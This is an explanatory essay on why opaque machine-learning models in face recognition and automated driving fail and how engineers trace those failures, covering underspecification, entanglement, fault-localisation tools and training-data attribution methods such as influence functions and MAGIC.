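# Finding and explaining the failures of opaque machine learning systems in face recognition and autonomous driving

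## What is an opaque system, and who asks it for reasons?

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Most current systems for recognising faces and driving cars rely on it. The resulting model is often opaque, meaning a person cannot work out its behaviour by examining its parts, even with full access to all of them. This causes little trouble while the model works. But when a shop's camera system matches an innocent customer to a known thief, or a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, people ask why, and the system's builders may have no answer.

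### From examples to weights

Take a program that must tell pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals. Its developer collects pictures and attaches the right answer, a label, to each. The program turns every picture into a list of numbers, x, whose entries are its features. The model holds a second list, θ, with one number for each feature. These numbers are the weights. In logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models, the program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

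h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

An output near 1 means "vehicle" and an output near 0 means "animal". Training starts from arbitrary weights. An algorithm computes the outputs for the labelled pictures, measures how far they are from the labels, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the total error. It repeats this until the error stops falling, so nobody chooses the final value of any weight.

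Face recognition and driving systems use deep neural networks, which stack many layers of such sums, each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A network of this kind can hold many millions of weights. In logistic regression, if a person has chosen the features, a reader can interpret a large weight on "has wheels". A deep network learns its own features, and Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018) explain in *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* that engineers then find it hard to isolate a functional area of the model or attach a meaning to it.

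An engineer with every weight on her disk can compute exactly what the network will output for any picture and inspect every intermediate number. But she still has no explanation of the result that is shorter than the computation itself. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), researchers at the car-parts maker DENSO, define a black box in much this way in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, as something whose internal activity one can observe and still not understand. Arpteg and colleagues go further and claim that if a model is inherently irreducible, any accurate explanation of it will be as complex as the model. They offer little support for this claim, and it concerns explanations of the whole model. An explanation of a single output, which is what most people ask for, could still be short and true.

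### Opacity, secrecy and lack of expertise

"Black box" can describe three situations, which Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning. A company may keep its model secret, to protect its business or to stop people from evading the system. A reader may lack the training to understand code or statistics. Or the model, at the scale that makes it useful, may be too complex to understand, even for a reader with both access and training. A court order can end secrecy and an expert witness can explain code or statistics, but neither makes the weights of a large network intelligible. Used strictly, "opaque model" refers only to the third situation.

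In practice the situations mix. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners with experience of critical systems, mainly in the automotive and telecommunications industries. Four said they could see the model only from outside. One of them, who worked on automatic driving systems, said the team cannot tell whether wrong behaviour comes from an error in classification, planning or execution, because the model comes from a supplier that does not want to share all the details. That model is opaque at least partly by contract. Full access might show the team which stage went wrong, though perhaps not why.

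Ten interviews are too few to show how common this arrangement is, but it is not limited to one firm. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) also notes that the black-box components of autonomous systems often come from third parties. So when a company says nobody can explain its system, it is worth asking whether someone could but is unwilling to.

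### Failure, fault and root cause

A failure is an output or action that does harm or breaks a requirement. A fault is a defect in data, training, code or design that makes a failure possible. A root cause is a fault whose removal would have prevented the failure.

*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) illustrates failures, faults and root causes with an invented example. A developer, Alice, trains a logistic regression on pictures of vehicles and animals. The failure is that the trained model classifies a small car as an animal. The script she used to collect the training pictures contained an error and labelled all five cars in the training set as animals. The wrong labels are faults in the data, and the script error is a fault in the code. The script error is also a root cause, because without it the labels would have been right and the model would have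 learned to classify cars as vehicles. If the training set had also contained one mislabelled elephant, that label would be a fault too. But correcting it would probably not have changed how the model classified the car, so it would not be a root cause of this failure.

Alice starts from the wrong output and works backwards through the code, as programmers usually do. This fails because the output depends on every weight, and the weights depend on every training picture. She then changes the label of one picture and retrains, but the result stays the same. It changes only when she switches the labels of sets of pictures that include several cars. The five wrong labels are therefore a root cause only as a group.

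Not everyone distinguishes these terms in the same way. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), a study of how developers handle failures in computer vision based on interviews with 18 practitioners, uses "fault" and "bug" for the root cause itself. Keeping "fault" and "root cause" separate helps engineers avoid the common mistake of repairing a defect and assuming that it caused the failure they were investigating.

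"Failure" also needs a careful definition, because a learned model gets some cases wrong even when its developers have made no mistake. No model is completely accurate, as Balayn and colleagues point out, so developers must choose the measure, the test data and the threshold for deciding that a model is failing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) says that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning and not a bug, and warns that talk of unavoidable error can get in the way of assigning blame. Suppose a contract allows a face recognition system one false alarm in every thousand searches. A single false alarm then breaks no requirement, but the definition above still counts it as a failure because it harms the person whom the police arrest as a result.

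### Face recognition and automated driving

A face recognition system used for security compares a new image of a face with stored ones. The new image may come from a camera at a shop entrance or a recording of a crime. The stored images, called the gallery, may be a shop's watchlist of banned people or a police force's custody photographs. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system computes a similarity score from two such lists. If the score exceeds a threshold that someone has set, the system reports a match. A false match is a reported match between images of two different people. Often a staff member compares the two images before anyone acts, so a wrongful stop can result from the network, the threshold, a blurred image, a wrong entry in the gallery, or the staff member's judgment.

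An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. With driver assistance, by contrast, a human must still supervise the driving. A classic ADS runs four stages in sequence. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering and braking. Kuwajima and colleagues give a simpler outline, in which learned models can handle perception and planning while conventional algorithms can handle control.

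With a chain of stages, an investigator can start by checking whether perception missed the pedestrian or a later stage mishandled her path after she was detected. In some newer designs, one network is trained to do the work of several stages, so the intermediate lists an investigator would want may not exist. In 2018, Arpteg and colleagues described the same change in image and speech recognition as a trade of transparency for accuracy.

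### Who asks for reasons

Whether a system is interpretable depends on who is trying to understand it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) starts from this idea and distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system: those who create it, those who operate it, those who make decisions based on its output, those affected by the decisions, those whose data trained it, and those who examine it afterwards. In security and driving, most requests for reasons come from four sources.

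| Who asks | In face recognition | In automated driving | What the answer must make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Developer of the matching system | Developer of the ADS or of one of its parts | Repairing the cause |
| Customer | Police force, shop | Car owner, robotaxi rider | Deciding whether to go on relying on the system |
| Affected person | Suspect, shopper | Pedestrian, driver of another car | Contesting what happened |
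| Regulator | Data protection authority | Vehicle safety agency | Finding evidence of a defect or a breach of the law |

Writers on explanation have not always distinguished the customer from the affected person. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) uses a single community of "users" for an insurer's director, the staff who operate its pricing tool and the clients whom the tool assesses. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) separates decision-makers, who need to know how far to trust a system, from impacted groups, who seek recourse or want to contest its output. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) also lists deployers and affected parties separately among its five classes.

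Face recognition and autonomous driving both affect people who are not the vendor's customers. A shop buys the face recognition service and a guard receives the alert, but a false match harms the shopper, who has no contract with the vendor and may not know that the camera is running. A robotaxi rider has at least accepted terms of service, which a pedestrian on the crossing has not. The rider is both a customer and an affected person if the car crashes with her in it. A dissatisfied customer can cancel the service or ask the vendor difficult questions before renewing, while an affected person who is not a customer depends on the law or the customer's goodwill.

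Their interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a lender may not want applicants to understand its scoring model too well, in case they game it. A police force could argue for keeping its match threshold secret on the same grounds, with some justification, since a person who knows how the system fails could use that knowledge to avoid a match. But an innocent person may need the same information to challenge the system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) accepts that system builders may owe an account to regulators, users and affected third parties, and that its form may vary with the recipient, but this leaves open who decides what each of them is told.

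### A diagnosis and a reason

A diagnosis names a cause, and if it is correct, removing that cause should prevent the failure from recurring. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* uses part of this test to define a "necessary" explanation, which is roughly a subset of the elements of a failed run whose removal avoids the failure. Such an explanation may still not be a full diagnosis. Removing a parked van from a simulated scene might prevent a collision, but engineers cannot remove parked vans from streets, and they would still have to find the defect in the driving system that the van exposed.

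A reason given to a person has a different purpose, which is to let that person understand or contest what happened. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes of explanation and separates justifying a decision from improving the model. It also distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". In face recognition, the similar distinction is between why the network gave two images a high score and whether the shopper is the person in the watchlist photograph. A receipt that places her in another town can settle the second question without explaining the network. The engineer who must prevent the next false match needs much more information than the shopper who contests this one. The shopper may need the two images, the score, the threshold and the name of whoever checked the result, none of which requires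 anyone to interpret the network's weights.

A reason can also satisfy its recipient and be false. In one of the credit examples that Martens and colleagues construct, the explanation cites "employment stability", which the model does not use. That explanation is not faithful, because it does not report what actually produced the output. In another example, an applicant learns that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but the lender deliberately withholds that she would also have been approved as a man. This explanation may be faithful, but it conceals her best ground for complaint. Faithfulness is therefore not enough when an affected person is owed reasons. It is also not enough for a diagnosis, since an accurate report of which inputs drove an output may not identify what was wrong with the training.

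### How software engineers framed the problem, 2016 to 2020

Software engineers already had a tradition of debugging, and they described learned models by what they lacked compared with ordinary programs. *Deep Learning* (2018), a critical appraisal of the field, reports that Peter Norvig of Google said in 2016 that machine learning did not yet have the incrementality, transparency and debuggability of classical programming. Also in 2016, Chakarov and colleagues wrote that a machine learning task involves relatively little code and a great deal of data, so its developers have to debug the data.

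Arpteg and colleagues studied seven projects at companies of different sizes and identified 12 challenges, including limited transparency and difficult troubleshooting. They explain that engineers usually manage a complex system by dividing it into simpler blocks, but they can't divide a trained network into blocks to examine one at a time. They also can't tell how well a network will perform before training and testing it. One of the seven projects, a detector of automated players in online poker, ended early despite promising results because it was hard to predict how well the finished product would work.

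Kuwajima and colleagues, writing about automated driving, emphasize specifications. They describe learned models as lacking a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness (stability when the input changes slightly). To see how much each lack matters, they checked all four against each of the 366 elements used to build the measures in SQuARE, an international standard for software quality. Of the 1,464 combinations, 20 were affected. Missing requirements specifications and weak robustness account for 15, and missing design specifications and the lack of interpretability for the other five.

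Opacity is a minor problem by this count, but the count treats all elements as equal. One of the five is the number of diagnostic functions useful for causal analysis, which they judged impossible to measure because there was no established method for diagnosing learned models. Their larger point about requirements is harder to discount, because a developer of automatic braking cannot list every kind of pedestrian the system must detect. Pedestrians may be old or young and may carry bags or umbrellas. When the system misses a pedestrian with an umbrella, the engineers may have no written requirement that makes the miss an error.

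## Why is there no faulty line of code to find?

Engineers usually debug a conventional program by checking its behaviour against a specification, reproducing the failure, locating the fault and repairing it. Suppose a car park's payment machine charges a driver for 23 hours when she stayed from 23:30 to 00:30. The tariff shows that the fee is wrong. An engineer enters the same two times, gets the same fee, and traces the calculation to a line that subtracts one clock time from the other without allowing for midnight. She corrects the line, and the rest of the program works as before. Each of these steps is harder with a learned model.

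### Where each step breaks down

Developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write a specification. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, observe that machine learning is required in exactly those cases where software logic cannot express the desired behaviour without outside data. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so a developer collects pictures and requires, say, that the model correctly label 99% of a test set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. The model may then miss a pedestrian without breaking any requirement.

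If someone saved the input and the weights, the wrong output is often easy to reproduce. The model itself is harder to reproduce because training typically starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. A second run on the same data therefore produces different weights, and sometimes a different answer for the picture that the model got wrong.

Neural networks hinder localisation more than any other part of debugging. When a conventional program fails, an engineer can ignore the lines that did not run. In a network, most of the weights contribute to every output and, as Alice found with her mislabelled cars, every weight depends on the whole training set. The original mistake also lies outside the weights. A developer may have collected too few night-time pictures of cyclists, labelled some of them wrongly, written training code that measures error in the wrong way, or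 chosen an architecture with too few layers. When the car fails to detect a cyclist, the output looks the same in all four cases.

Engineers usually fix a failure by changing the data or the training code and training the model again. They seldom edit weights by hand, since each weight affects many outputs. Retraining shifts all the weights and can cause errors on inputs the model used to handle correctly.

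### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even with clean data and correct code, a good test score may not show how a model will behave in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training pipeline (the data, the architecture and the training procedure) is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The score gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so chance details of training determine which one the developer gets.

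Their simplest illustration is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

where S of the N people in the population are still susceptible, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Early case counts therefore reveal only the value of β − 1/D. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give 0.2, and they fit the early counts equally well. But with β = 0.3 and D = 10, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, while with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is about 5%. Which values a fitting program returns depends on its starting guess. An engineer who searched the program for the error in a bad forecast would find nothing, because every line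 is correct.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on another collection, and ran the final stage of its training on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how some starting weights were set. All copies then took the ordinary ImageNet test and several stress tests. Some stress tests used ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial damage, such as pixelation. Another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar kinds of object in deliberately varied settings. The table gives the copies' mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation, a measure of the spread between copies,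 in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 have almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test, but their accuracies spread more than twenty times as widely on pixelated pictures. A copy's ordinary score is almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. The copies differ much less on pictures with altered brightness and on ObjectNet.

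The seed explains only part of the problem, though. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average, while the spread among the 50 copies is only 2.4 points, so all of them share most of the weakness. But the copies differ far more in their answers to individual pictures, which matter most to someone investigating a single failure, than in their average accuracy. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

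The medical results are similar but weaker. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier varied in their accuracy for different skin types, but chance could account for most of this variation, and D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They also trained 100 copies of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a copy's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

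Face recognition and driving systems also use deep networks for images, so it is reasonable to expect something similar in them, although the study covers neither. Two versions of a face recognition network could have the same false match rate but make their false matches on different shoppers.

Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that leads every copy of a model to make the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink did predict the label in the training data, so any model with the best possible score would have used it. This suggests that an engineer could train several copies early on and see how many repeat the failure. If all of them do, she should look for a fault that the runs share, such as the ink. If only some do, the data and the test probably don't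 determine the behaviour.

Random variation also makes it harder to confirm a root cause. Suppose 60% of the models trained by a pipeline miss a certain cyclist. An engineer corrects a batch of labels, retrains once, and the new model detects the cyclist. Without the correction, a retrained model would still have detected the cyclist 40% of the time. Five successes in a row would be better evidence, since they would happen by luck only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), but training a large driving network five times is expensive. In such a pipeline, a root cause is at best a fault whose removal makes the failure less likely.

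### Correcting one part can break another

A correct repair can also cause a failure somewhere else. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, attribute this to what they call entanglement. A machine learning system mixes its input signals, so engineers cannot improve one in isolation. Suppose a logistic regression recognises vehicles partly by their wheels and partly by their windows. If a new camera blurs the wheels, retraining will reduce the weight on wheels and may increase the weight on windows, although nothing about the windows has changed. Changes to the data or the training settings can also have such side effects. Sculley and colleagues summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which is an overstatement, since many changes make no visible difference. They also argue from experience rather than measurements. Still, engineers often cannot tell beforehand which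 changes will matter.

Entanglement can cross from one component to another. In an invented example, a car has a detector that reports the positions of obstacles and a planner that decides where to stop. The detector reports every obstacle 2 m too near. Engineers tuned the planner on this car until the stopping distance seemed right, and it now stops 1 m before the reported position. The true gap is therefore 3 m, which meets a requirement of at least 2 m. Then another team corrects the detector's error. The planner still stops 1 m before the reported position, which is now the true position, so the gap falls to 1 m and no longer meets the requirement.

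| Detector's error | Planner's margin | True gap | At least 2 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m too near | 1 m | 3 m | Yes |
| None | 1 m | 1 m | No |
| 2 m too near | 2 m | 4 m | Yes |
| None | 2 m | 2 m | Yes |

The root cause is the planner's 1 m margin, which did no harm while the detector's error compensated for it. The failure begins when an update corrects the detector, so an engineer who checks the latest change will suspect the detector. Undoing the update would stop the failure, but the update can't be the root cause because it isn't a defect. If the teams had raised the margin to 2 m before correcting the detector, the car would have met the requirement throughout.

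In this example the margin is a number that someone can find in the planner's code. A learned planner would have adapted to the detector's error through many weights, none of which is the margin. Sculley and colleagues at Google describe the general case, in which a model is fitted to a miscalibrated input signal and a silent correction of the signal then disrupts the model. Engineers can guard against this by keeping a frozen copy of the old signal in use until they have vetted the new one, although the system then runs on outdated information. When engineers stack several models, each correcting the output of the one before, they may reach what the Google team calls an improvement deadlock, in which making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

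### Assigning blame in a chain of components

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how such interactions affect a real system that writes picture captions. The system has three learned components. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the picture, each with a confidence score. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns the words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker then picks the caption that best fits the picture.

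The system captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture showed no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a confidence of only 0.57, the language model had formed an implausible sentence from it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which retells the case, adds that the sentence ranked only 108th among the 500 candidates. Better output from any of the three components might have prevented the caption, so it is hard to blame one of them.

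Nushi and colleagues therefore asked which repair would help most. They paid crowdworkers to correct the output of one component, passed the corrected output to the rest of the system, and had workers judge the resulting captions. On 1,000 pictures, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's output raised this to 68.0%, correcting the language model's to 59.3%, and correcting the reranker's to 73.6%. Making all three corrections raised it to 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

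Correcting the detector's word list made some captions worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Once the list was corrected, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, though a difference of seven pictures in a thousand could be due to chance.

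Over the whole set, however, entanglement made little difference. Correcting the three components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, and correcting them all together gained 29.1. A team that could improve only one component could have relied on the separate figures to choose which. The full set of corrections cost only $1,850. But these gains assume near-perfect components, which retraining may not produce. The method also requires people to read and correct what passes between components, which they cannot do in a driving system built as a single network.

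Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, later developed Pandora, a set of tools for describing when such a system fails. It groups inputs by topic and fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict failures in each group. They suggest that a report on a face recogniser might show that it makes more mistakes with old men who wear glasses. This is more useful to an engineer than an average error rate, which can hide a cluster of failures in a small group. But it is still a correlation, so the engineer can't tell from it whether the training data had too few such men or the network has trouble with reflections.

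### What automatic fault localisation achieves

Sometimes there is a faulty line of code. A developer may forget to rescale pixel values before training or choose the wrong loss function, the formula that measures the network's error, and the network then learns badly or not at all. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) describes a tool of the same name for finding such faults in programs that use Keras, a popular library for neural networks. While the network trains, the tool records each layer's outputs, the loss, the accuracy and the changes to the weights. It raises an alarm if, for example, a value becomes infinite or undefined, a layer's average output stops changing, or the loss does not fall for a long time. The tool also reports the layer and the stage of training at which the problem appeared.

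In a test on 40 faulty programs from the question site Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub, DeepLocalize detected a fault in 34 and localised it in 21, meaning that it named the right layer or setting. Three monitoring functions that come with Keras together detected faults in 32 programs and localised none. The improvement is almost entirely in localisation, and DeepLocalize still failed to localise the fault in nearly half of the programs. Sometimes it pointed to the wrong layer, because an error in one layer affects its neighbours.

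Most of the test programs were also small. Of the 30 from Stack Overflow, 23 had fewer than 10,000 weights and other adjustable numbers, while a face recognition network may have many millions. Because all 40 programs were faulty, the counts do not show how often the tool would report a fault in a sound one.

DeepLocalize targets faults that disturb training: a bad learning rate (which sets how much each training step changes the weights), badly scaled inputs, and unsuitable loss functions or activation functions (which transform a layer's output). It does not target missing or unrepresentative training data, or a wrong number of layers. A pedestrian detector whose training pictures contained no umbrellas could train smoothly, and the tool would probably report no fault. Most failures of deployed systems come after training that looked successful, so this limitation matters more for face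 recognition and driving than the score of 21 out of 40.

*DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026), a more recent tool, starts with the data. It runs up to 80 predefined checks, 17 of them for images, on the training data, the labels, the split between training and test sets, and the model's performance. Language models then interpret the results, propose causes and rank them by severity and confidence. In a consulting project on measuring food waste from photographs, DeepFix reported that 75% of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training set. It also found large differences in brightness and colour between the two sets, and inferred that the company had not standardised how it took the pictures.

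That is a useful finding, but it comes from one project. Seydou and Sharma have not yet run a benchmark, so there is no success rate to compare with DeepLocalize's. They also warn that the language models may invent causes and that a person must check those causes. DeepFix therefore supplies hypotheses, which an engineer still has to test by changing the data and retraining. Its focus on data addresses a recognised gap. Seydou and Sharma cite a 2025 survey in which Nguyen and colleagues report that research on testing machine learning remains fragmented and gives too little attention to faults in data processing and in the use of software libraries.

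### How practitioners handle failures

Such tools help only if engineers use them. Balayn and colleagues recruited 18 practitioners from companies and public organisations. All had worked for at least three years as data scientists, data engineers or software engineers for machine learning, but their experience with computer vision varied. Each received a hypothetical image classifier and had to decide whether to deploy it or deal with its failures first, while interviewers asked about goals, methods and tools.

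The participants followed very different procedures, often involving other people, and had no common standard for when a model is ready. They could find and correct some faults, but they often missed others and overlooked whole types of failure. Most did not know the research on debugging machine learning, and they generally did not use the tools that came out of it. The interviews used an invented scenario, and participants may be more thorough at work, where they have colleagues and more time. Even so, the findings are a reason not to assume that a company has applied a diagnostic method just because researchers have published one.

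Balayn and colleagues do not recommend a standard procedure, because the right one depends heavily on the use. They call for more guidance and for tools that cover more kinds of failure and fault, including brittleness and faults in a dataset's content, which DeepLocalize leaves out.

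## Can a failure be traced back to the training data?

An engineer can test directly for faults in a dataset's content by removing a suspect training example, retraining the model and checking whether the failure disappears. If it does, the example meets the definition of a root cause, unless random variation between training runs explains the change. Training-data attribution tries to predict the results of such tests without running them, by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output.

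### Removing an example and retraining

Leave-one-out retraining repeats the test for every training example in turn. With 50,000 pictures and an hour per training run, one machine would need more than five years. The method could also miss examples that cause a failure only in combination, like Alice's five mislabelled cars. Testing every group of examples would solve this, but n examples form 2ⁿ groups. Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the examples by considering every group, so nobody can compute them exactly, even for tiny datasets (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, *Bergson*, 2026).

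### The influence function

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a shortcut from statistics to estimate the effect of deleting a training example. They calculate what would happen if the example counted slightly more or less in training, then extrapolate. The derivation has four steps.

1. Training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). At the minimum, the gradient (slope) ∇R(θ̂) is zero.
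2. Give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n.
3. The new minimum lies at θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient of this new sum is zero. Approximating the gradient near θ̂ by a straight line gives ε∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
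4. Because ε is small, drop the ε term inside the square brackets. This leaves Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Setting ε = −1/n and multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the estimated change in that loss after deleting z:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the result is negative, deleting the example should reduce the error on the test case, so the example may have contributed to that error. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training data, on which the loss rises more when the weights change in some directions than in others.

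For a network with 10 million weights, the Hessian would have 10¹⁴ entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. For each test case, they approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient once, then combine the result with the gradient of each training example.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and always predicts θ. Its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a value z is ½(z − θ)². The total loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4.

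The gradient of the loss on the 10 is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1. The estimated effect of deleting the 10 is

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂) = ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

which would move the prediction from 4 to 2.5. But retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

The gap arises because step 4 ignored how deleting the example changes the curvature. Without the 10, the curvature is 1 − ¼ = ¾, so the same gradient moves the weight further, by −1.5 / ¾ = −2. This corrected answer is exact only because the loss is quadratic.

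In this model, the estimate falls short of the true change by a fraction equal to the share of the data deleted. That share is a quarter here and would be negligible for one example in 50,000, but the error matters for large groups. Deleting both the 3 and the 10 gives an estimated prediction of 2.75, but the actual prediction is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5, so the estimate captures only half of the change.

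Estimating the test loss adds a second error. For a test value of 2, the test gradient is 4 − 2 = 2, so the estimated change in loss is 2 × (−1.5) = −3. This is impossible because the loss started at 2 and cannot fall below zero.

### From logistic regression to deep networks

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the two matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples.

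The scores also helped find wrong labels. Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the labels in a collection of emails marked as spam or not spam, then simulated a person checking the most influential emails first. This repaired the dataset after fewer checks than going through the emails at random or starting with those on which the model had the highest loss.

However, the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither assumption usually holds for a deep network. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) cites *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and later work for the finding that even the best estimates typically correlated only moderately with the results of retraining.

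One reply is that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of full retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to Bae and colleagues (2022) the point that, in deep networks, the usual approximations can have an entirely different interpretation. The formula estimates a small change from the finished weights, whereas full retraining starts again from random weights and may reach different final ones. Koh and Liang's test of the small network was closer to what the formula estimates, since they deleted each example and continued training from the finished weights. The reply may explain the low correlations, but it does not help an engineer who needs to predict the result of retraining from scratch.

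### Datamodels, TRAK and a common score

A datamodel predicts a model's output directly from the choice of training data. To build one, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for the test case. They then fit a linear equation:

predicted output = b + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + βₙwₙ

where wᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if it was not. The coefficient βᵢ is the attribution score of example i. This avoids the Hessian but takes many training runs. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs far fewer. It works from the gradients of a few trained models and compresses them by random projection. EK-FAC, another widely used method, keeps the influence function and approximates the Hessian.

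Researchers compare attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They delete random subsets of the training data, often 1% at a time, and retrain the model without each subset. They then measure each retrained model's loss on a test case and use the attribution scores to predict that loss. The LDS is the rank correlation between the measured and predicted losses, averaged over test cases. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models correctly, and 0 is no better than chance. If it swapped the middle two of four models, the score would be 0.8.

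The LDS ignores the size of the changes. It is also usually measured on random deletions, while an engineer wants to delete the examples with the worst scores. Quirke and colleagues tested targeted deletion on a language model with 7 billion weights that they had trained further on biosecurity texts. Deleting the 10% of tokens (word fragments) that MAGIC, a recent attribution method, ranked as most influential raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

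### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC computes the influence function for a deep network without approximating the Hessian. It predicts how one particular model would have behaved with different data, whereas Datamodels and TRAK predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that the same data always produce the same model. They can then treat training as a single calculation and differentiate its result with respect to the weight given to each training example.

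The program works backwards from the finished model. At each training step, it reloads the network's state, calculates how much each example in that step affected the final test loss, and carries the gradient back to the previous step. An example's score is the sum of its effects over all steps. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so the program saves a few and recomputes the rest.

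The table compares the performance of MAGIC and some alternatives. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs, ResNet-9 is an image classifier with about 10 million weights, and fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Quirke and colleagues ran their comparison independently of MAGIC's developers. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tested SPELL, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, and *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models learning arithmetic.

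| Model and part of training covered | Method | LDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, full training | MAGIC | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, full training | MAGIC | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, full training | SPELL, at a tenth of the backward passes | 0.34 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-2B (2 billion weights), fine-tuning | MAGIC | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
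| GPT-2 (125 million weights), fine-tuning | MAGIC | 0.98 | Quirke and colleagues |
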